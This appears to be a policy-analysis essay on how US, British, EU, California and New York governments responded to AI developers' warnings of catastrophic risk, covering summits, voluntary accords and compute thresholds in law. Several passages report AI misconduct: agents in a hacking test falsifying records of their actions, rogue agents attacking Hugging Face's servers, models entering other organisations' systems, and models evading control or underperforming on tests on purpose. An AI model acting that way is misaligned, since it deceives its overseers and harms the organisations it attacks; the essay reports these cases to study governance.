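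At a meeting at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes another passage, about substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This passage divides the danger into misuse and loss of control, as the developers had, and both the American and Chinese governments accepted the declaration.

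The declaration used the word "catastrophic" and avoided "extinction" and "existential". "Catastrophic" was easier to agree on because a delegate who feared a huge cyberattack and one who feared the end of humanity could both accept it. The declaration also covered bias and privacy, and it imposed no binding duties. At the same meeting, several leading companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test their new models.

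Sunak had said in his October speech that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. His government never introduced a law on frontier models. The AI Safety Institute lasted, and its successor built the simulated network that OpenAI's models defeated in 2026. The warnings therefore helped create a capable group of testers who could warn ministers of dangers but had no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

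### The United States in 2023

The evidence for the United States is more mixed, partly because President Biden's officials already had an agenda for AI. In October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which focused on discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions.

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google's Sundar Pichai at the White House. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The meeting came three days after Hinton's resignation became public, and before Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement. Harris's statement afterwards covered safety and security along with civil rights, privacy and jobs. The meeting suggests that the White House was paying much more attention to AI, but it doesn't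 show that catastrophe was its main concern.

The companies' influence is easier to see in the voluntary commitments that officials negotiated with them over the next eleven weeks. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to have people try to break their models before release. The dangers to look for included help with biological weapons and models' ability to "self-replicate", or copy themselves. The *Blueprint* contained nothing like the self-replication test, but the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for that ability in March, and Altman had suggested such a test to senators in May. The list also included bias and discrimination, so the White House kept its own concerns and added the developers'.

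Many of the commitments applied only to future models more powerful than GPT-4 and its competitors. The pause letter had used nearly the same threshold, but it called for developers to stop there, while the White House only wanted them to test. Officials could move fast because they didn't need a vote in Congress. The companies could agree because the promises largely described what the best of them already did.

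Officials' accounts point to several causes of concern about AI. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard AI clone a voice. He added that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI is the villain, and that it gave him more to worry about. Reed was probably half joking about the film, but existing products could already clone voices and make fake pictures, and people could find that unsettling without a warning from a chief executive.

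On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Harris challenged the developers' use of the word "existential" in a speech in London. She imagined an older man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She wanted governments to deal with the full range of harms, as critics of the extinction statement had asked.

Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed "insight forums" between September and December 2023. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with union leaders and civil-rights campaigners. When Schumer asked them whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. One forum dealt with "doomsday scenarios", and the others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

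Schumer's group published its conclusions in May 2024. Wasil and Durgin quote its advice that committees should define artificial general intelligence better and work out how likely it was and how large its risks would be. The group also recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but there was little follow-up, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report.

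Wasil and Durgin also show which parts of the warnings American politicians adopted. In 2024 Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King wrote that experts believed AI could one day help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Such misuse is a familiar kind of national security problem. Statements about AI destroying humanity by itself were rarer, though Representative Don Beyer said he could not afford to ignore people like Hinton, and that "one in a 1000 happens". Wasil and Durgin collected only statements that took extreme risks seriously, so their collection shows how such politicians described the danger, but not how many politicians agreed with them.

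### ChatGPT, public opinion, money and China

ChatGPT doesn't explain why Sunak's government turned to loss of control, though it is the most obvious alternative explanation. Officials elsewhere reacted to the product without adopting the warnings. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT because of how OpenAI collected personal data and because children could use it. In April, China published draft rules for generative AI that were mostly about the content such systems could produce. Later Chinese standards, which Wasil and Durgin quote, required providers to suspend users who repeatedly tried to obtain illegal or "unhealthy" content. ChatGPT was enough to make these governments act on AI, but they acted on problems they already cared about.

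The warnings alone were not enough to make governments act. Altman had called superhuman AI a threat to humanity in 2015, and no government noticeably responded. The best explanation for the response in 2023 is that ChatGPT got officials' attention and the warnings then influenced what they focused on.

Many Americans were already uneasy about AI before the extinction statement. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-May 2023, 61% thought it could threaten civilisation. In August, the Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 38% the previous December. That rise could have come from people trying ChatGPT as well as from people reading about Hinton's warnings, so it doesn't show how much the warnings contributed.

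Most Americans now share the concern. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll which found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies. Many people therefore want the guardrails those leaders ask for, even though they distrust the leaders. But people who tell a pollster they want guardrails may not care enough to change their vote, and for most of this period politicians could ignore the issue with little political risk.

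Money also helped to spread the warnings. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding Horizon, an organisation that paid the salaries of AI staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this network directed lawmakers' attention towards distant catastrophes and licensing. A month earlier Politico had described links between Sunak's taskforce and people who feared such catastrophes.

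Politico showed that the network had access, but not that it changed any particular decision. Kingdon's theory suggests why access mattered. When ChatGPT made politicians want to do something about AI, people who had spent years thinking about catastrophe already had staff in the right offices and proposals ready. Their money did not win over Congress, which passed no law of the kind they wanted. Much larger sums later failed to win Congress over for the other side too. According to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, well-funded groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

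Competition with China has been used as an argument both for talking to China and for racing it. In 2023 it was a reason to invite the Chinese government to Bletchley, because rules that left out one of the two leading countries would be worth less, but Sunak's critics saw it as a reason to keep China away. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese national standard that told providers to be careful with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, the same abilities that Western developers had been testing for. This complicates the usual assumption among politicians who oppose regulation that China will not restrain its own companies.

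### Paris and the new names

By February 2025 the agenda had changed, although the warnings continued. President Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI soon after taking office in January. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model nearly as good as the best American ones, and many people in Washington concluded that the American lead over China was smaller than they had thought.

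The third international summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The hosts had dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries signed the closing declaration. The United States refused, as did Britain, which had started the summits fifteen months earlier. Amodei called the meeting a missed opportunity.

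Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he told the centre to evaluate dangers to cybersecurity and biosecurity.

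The name changes affected work on catastrophic misuse less than they seemed to. Both institutes kept testing models for the dangers that Amodei had described to the Senate in 2023. In Britain the change mainly hurt research on bias. People who criticised the focus on extinction because they were worried about present harms had hoped for the opposite. The word "security" suited governments that disliked the idea of restraining an industry but were happy to protect the country from terrorists and hackers.

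The Paris summit is an imperfect test of whether warnings can persuade a hostile government, because Altman, one of the main people giving them, publicly opposed mandatory approval of models that May. A better test came when the developers agreed again.

### September 2026

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September and Amodei's essay four days later were stronger warnings than those of 2023 in almost every way. Amodei described a particular kind of attack and said when it might come, and his main rivals supported him. The Hugging Face attack had also provided evidence that nobody had in 2023.

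Trump rejected the warnings within a day. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he blamed unspecified "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

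According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He took the unusual request as a sign of a trick, though some people see it as a reason to think the developers are sincere.

David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, replied more carefully. He suspected Amodei of regulatory capture, and he thought the companies wanted a slowdown partly because they could face enormous lawsuits if their products helped someone carry out a damaging cyberattack. But he also wrote, "I don't see what you see in the lab", and told the companies they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down.

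Sacks was right that a company frightened by its own model can stop working on it, but his answer does not help a company that will stop only if its competitors do. His answer also shows a weakness of warnings based on secret evidence. A politician who cannot see the evidence can accept that it may be frightening and still leave the decision to the people who can see it.

The administration had already acted on a narrower danger. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against hacking. It used export control laws because no AI safety law applied. The government was therefore more willing to stop a particular model over a specific danger than to slow the whole industry over a general fear.

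Congress was divided, though not entirely by party. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the companies could "self-police" and a moratorium would mean losing the race to China. Democrats mostly wanted stronger rules. But the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, asked for a vote on a bill to test advanced models. Another Republican, Thom Tillis, rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to lead. Roll Call found at least four bipartisan bills or drafts in circulation, none with enough support to pass.

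Senate rules and the House calendar made action even less likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the election as "essentially shut" by 16 September. Some senators doubted that Congress could have acted anyway. Rick Scott, a Republican from Florida, asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing things that Congress had failed to do, including passing a budget.

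Not everyone in Congress saw the race with China as a reason to oppose safety rules. On 24 September, while Trump was meeting President Xi Jinping, the AI working group of the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) sent Trump a letter asking for the United States and China to coordinate on testing and incident reporting. Trump's position was that the United States "rejects" any global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026).

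### A task force from a president who called it a hoax

After rejecting the warnings, Trump hosted a White House lunch on 29 September for more than two dozen technology leaders, including Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* that Amodei raised safety concerns and that Trump came out praising "tremendous self-regulation". The same day, Trump signed an order replacing the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The new term is unrelated to "superintelligence" as the warnings use the word.

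By the next day, Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he set up a task force with that name in early October. The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

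Three weeks after calling the subject of the warnings a hoax, Trump created a body to deal with it. The timing suggests that the warnings set his agenda, but they had much less effect on his policy. Johnson had already said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to Washington and that their companies could regulate themselves, and the accord took that form.

### The midterms and after

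On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

Fear of AI catastrophe does not explain the result. According to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the issues voters named, at 1%. Yet when he asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres. Those votes were about local effects, such as living next to a very large building that uses a lot of electricity.

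The warnings may still have had an indirect effect. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that executives' public statements about job losses and other dangers had added to an older distrust of technology companies. If he is right, the warnings made voters more anxious but no more willing to trust the people who gave them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain more about a world changing too fast for them to control than about anything in particular that AI had done.

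Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that the midterm votes would help decide what happened to AI, although AI had not decided most of them. He wrote the morning after the election that the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 members of the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House even if every Democrat agreed.

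Seven Republicans were among the 26 House members who founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). In its announcement, the caucus warned of "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems", nearly the same terms as the developers used in their 2023 statements. It gave more recent events as its reason for acting, citing the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's report that its own models had entered other organisations' systems.

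Don Beyer, one of the caucus's leaders, had talked about one-in-a-thousand risks two years earlier. At the start of December he and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, published a draft bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it the strongest of three serious proposals. It was the first to deal directly with "pacing", less than three months after Amodei's essay made the word popular. Politicians had moved from calling for action to drafting specific measures, though none of the three bills had passed. That week's AI hearings were mainly about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China through another company, an older worry competing for Congress's time.

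On 3 December the task force's leaders and the companies also set deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have until January to set control standards and hold board reviews. These auditors resemble the embedded evaluators that Amodei had asked for, but the companies choose them and no law protects their independence.

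### When a warning leads to action

The next table sets out the cases side by side, as the fourth test requires.

| Case | Warnings from developers | Widely used AI product | Attitude of the leader | What the government did about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A few | No | Little interest | Almost nothing |
| Italy, spring 2023 | Yes | Yes | Regulator concerned with privacy | Nothing; it blocked ChatGPT over personal data |
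| Britain, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Wanted to lead on AI safety | Held a summit and founded a testing institute |
| United States, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Concerned, with other priorities too | Obtained voluntary commitments, among other steps |
| United States, early 2025 | Yes, but OpenAI was softening its requests | Yes | Opposed | Revoked Biden's order and renamed its institute |
| United States, autumn 2026 | Stronger and more specific | Yes | Opposed | Signed a nonbinding accord and set up a task force |

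Governments' responses seem to depend more on the attitude of the person in charge than on the strength of the warning. The warnings were much stronger in the autumn of 2026 than in the summer of 2023, but the US government began by denying that there was a problem and then did about as much as it had in 2023. Sunak and Trump both treated AI as a contest their countries could win, but Sunak thought Britain could win it by being good at safety, while Trump thought safety rules would help China.

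The developers' request also became more demanding. In 2023 governments could satisfy them with a summit, an institute and promises that the companies were glad to make. In September 2026 Amodei was asking for limits on the speed of the most valuable industry in the country. Even Trump accepted auditors and incident reports, which place little burden on the companies, but he refused a slowdown. A more sympathetic president might have refused it too. Because there are so few cases, and the leader and the request changed together, nobody can say which change mattered more.

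Incidents seem to persuade politicians who distrust the people giving the warnings. A senator who thinks Altman and Amodei are advertising their products, or trying to keep out rivals, can still read an account of what 700 agents did to another company's servers. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who used to work in the technology industry, described the general pattern bluntly: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." In their letter asking for a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that attacks by rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts", and the founders of the House caucus also began with incidents.

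## How laws came to define catastrophic risk

A law on catastrophic AI risk, unlike a warning about it, has to specify how much harm counts as catastrophic, which models are covered and what their developers must do. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, California and New York have all written such rules, none of which mentions human extinction. Under California's rules, a risk to as few as 51 people can count as catastrophic.

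### From dangerous abilities to numbers of casualties

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a dangerous kind of model rather than a catastrophe. Its official text (Federal Register, 2023) describes a "dual-use foundation model" as a general model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. For example, such a model might make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which people sometimes get around.

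California's bill SB 1047 defined "critical harm" by its results. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with little supervision. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes a legislative analysis that described the bill's concern as "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise on a new approach.

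Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI legislation, gives the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

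- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list follows the developers' own division between misuse and loss of control, but the casualty threshold does not come from them. In the summer of 2025 the bill still required more than 100 casualties, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The findings at the start of the final law explain neither that figure nor the final one. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also used 100 deaths at first, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025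 and an amended one in March 2026. The amended text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word.

The EU's AI Act uses a much broader definition than the American ones and sets no casualty threshold. *Article 3* defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

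The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is closer to the warnings of 2023. Developers can choose to follow it as a way to meet their duties under the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those who do must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

| Text | Danger | Models covered | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
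|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Models that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks, or evade human control | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or over 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) and code of practice (2025) | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Presumed to include those over 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can add others | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
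| California SB 1047 (2024) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage in some cases | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Be able to shut a model down, hire auditors, withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
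| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### What the laws make developers do

SB 53 places its main duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. Each must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. These summaries matter because a company may use its most capable model for months before selling it.

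The company must follow its own framework, but it chooses what the framework contains. It may also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause would have been lawful under these rules.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year. A late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits from 2030. New York's fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same $20 billion company, the maximum would be $600 million.

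The EU also goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk. Under the code, CSET explains, they repeatedly assess and reduce each risk until it is acceptable. However, each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the code leaves companies some of the same freedom as SB 53 does.

### Why legislators count arithmetic

All five texts use training compute to decide which models they cover, although the EU uses it only as a presumption. Developers can estimate it with the usual rule of thumb:

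training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict a token, a network performs about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

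Meta's training compute for the model was nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of the one in Biden's order and SB 53. Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach that higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The same model can therefore be presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law and fall outside California's frontier rules.

Compute is a practical threshold because companies can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it. It is also much harder to fake than a test score, because a model can do badly on a test on purpose. A high threshold automatically exempts small companies, which cannot afford the training. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

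Biden's order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The requirement covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that minimum could perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Training uses only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, so at 40% it would take about a month. Officials would have known where someone could train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, even if nobody had announced one.

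The main objection to compute thresholds is that the danger comes from a model's capabilities, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. If better algorithms double the value of each calculation every year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP a little over three years later, and SB 53 would not cover the new model.

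SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training, so companies cannot avoid the threshold by moving work to that stage. But neither counts the compute a model uses when answering, which can make it more capable. An attacker who lets a model work on a problem for a week may get much further than a tester who gives it an hour.

Compute thresholds can miss small specialised models. The drug-design system that proposed chemical weapons in 2022 was far below all of these thresholds. Biden's order set a limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered some small specialised systems. SB 53 has no equivalent and covers only general models trained on broad data. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense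 of security. SB 53, which he later signed, has the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 1047.

Legislators can reduce these problems by updating the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify any new definition. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the EU's threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and lets it classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities. The EU's threshold was still 10²⁵ operations in July 2026. Compute works reasonably well as a simple first filter for deciding which companies must test their models, but it is a poor substitute for the tests.

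### Hard cases

Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to release a poison that kills 40 people. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so the attack would meet it if another 11 people were seriously injured. With no injuries, it would fall short unless it also did more than $1 billion of damage. The developer might still have to report it, because the reporting duty covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A prosecutor could argue that this phrase includes an attack that might easily have killed hundreds, while the company could answer that only 40 people died. If the 40 died because the model had escaped its developer's control, the developer would clearly have to report it, since a single injury is enough in that case. In the EU, one death can make a failure a "serious incident".

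California's SB 53 may not cover many small harms that add up to a large one. If a model working without supervision commits 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the total loss is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the law's limit. SB 53 does not define "incident", so the result depends on whether a court treats the frauds as one. The case against applying SB 53 would be much clearer if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, because the deaths would not come from one incident and would probably not involve any of the three listed acts. The EU's definition handles both cases better because it considers a model's reach. It is also the only one of these definitions that clearly includes discrimination, the present harm that critics of the extinction statement raised most often.

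SB 53 requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how open to dispute these conditions are. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking, not of deception, and some of them falsified records of what they had done. That seems to meet the first condition. Whether the falsification showed a materially higher risk of more than 50 casualties is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI would be the first to judge it. The public could not easily check that judgment, because California keeps incident reports secret and need not publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027.

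SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the AI model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who closely directs a model through an attack can therefore do more than $1 billion of damage without creating a catastrophic risk under the law. Biden's order did not exclude attacks directed by people. The exclusion is odd, because human hackers already use AI and hacking is the danger for which evidence has grown fastest.

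Druzin and colleagues argue that existing laws fail to address extinction, and that governments have a duty under international law to act even though the risk is uncertain. They are too harsh on Biden's order, which they describe as limited to issues such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. The order also dealt with weapons and with models that evade human control. California's SB 53 covers extinction too, since it applies to risks of more than 50 deaths. The stronger criticism is that the law sets the same duties for developers, and the same maximum fine of $1 million, for a risk of extinction as for a risk of 51 deaths.

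### Voluntary review, and an unpublished framework

The federal government did not replace Biden's order until 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), drops the compute threshold and instructs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".

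Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The section does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

Testing what a model can do avoids the main weakness of measuring compute, but this test covers only hacking. A model that could help to design a biological virus but was bad at hacking would not qualify, although Biden's order would have covered it. Because the test is classified, developers will find it hard to know in advance whether the rules apply, and outsiders cannot judge whether the limit is sensible.

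The administration finished the framework for this review in August, but the official who confirmed this to reporters gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He noted that the public did not know which models it covered, who could see the framework, or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so at least one company could still do so.

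Conner's label is formally wrong, because a licensing authority can refuse permission and the order creates no such power. It is still plausible as a description of practice, because Trump's administration temporarily banned two Anthropic models in the same month that he signed the order. A developer that remembers the ban may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. But outsiders cannot tell how much pressure the government applies without the text of the framework.

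### The bills in Congress

Roll Call described three bipartisan bills in September 2026 that would put federal rules into law:

- Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk, and would override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department run a programme to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control.
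- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch", and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

None of the three had become law by early December. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. The same applies to the draft on pacing that Don Beyer and two colleagues published at the start of December.

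The Obernolte–Trahan bill would change the least for developers, since SB 53 already makes them publish such frameworks. Its effect would depend on whether the federal duties were as strict as the state ones they displaced. Trahan also wants the Commerce Department to be responsible for AI safety, "out in the open where the public can see it", which would be better than a secret framework. Trump tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

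Lieu and Moran's bill would give officials the most power, but a shutdown order works only if someone notices the danger in time and the model has not already copied itself elsewhere. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme could provide some warning, so the two bills would work better together.

### What became of the requests of 2023

| Request in 2023 | Closest legal text | Main difference |
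|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models | The EU AI Act | Developers need no permission in advance, though the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model |
| Tests for abilities such as self-copying | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked; SB 53 lets each company choose its tests |
| Independent audits | SB 1047 | Vetoed; SB 53 only makes companies describe how they use outside assessors |
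| Government tracking of large computing clusters | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked |
| A six-month pause | None | The Lieu–Moran bill would allow shutdown orders, but not a general halt |
| An international agency | None | The EU's rules do bind foreign companies that offer models in Europe |

From January 2027, New York bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day. The requirement is a little like a licence, but a company could meet it even if its model were dangerous, because the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details.

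Legislators adopted the developers' description of the danger much more readily than their remedies. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in nearly every text, and so do thresholds that spare small companies, as Altman had wanted. Some developers resisted when a remedy was close to becoming law. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate to require licences. It argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

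The state laws mostly require companies to do what they were already doing. The California and New York legislatures both wrote in their findings that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough. The laws are therefore weak evidence that the warnings persuaded legislators to impose requirements the industry did not want. This overlap with existing practice also explains why the laws were comparatively easy to pass, and why they do little to stop a company that follows its own framework from releasing a dangerous model.
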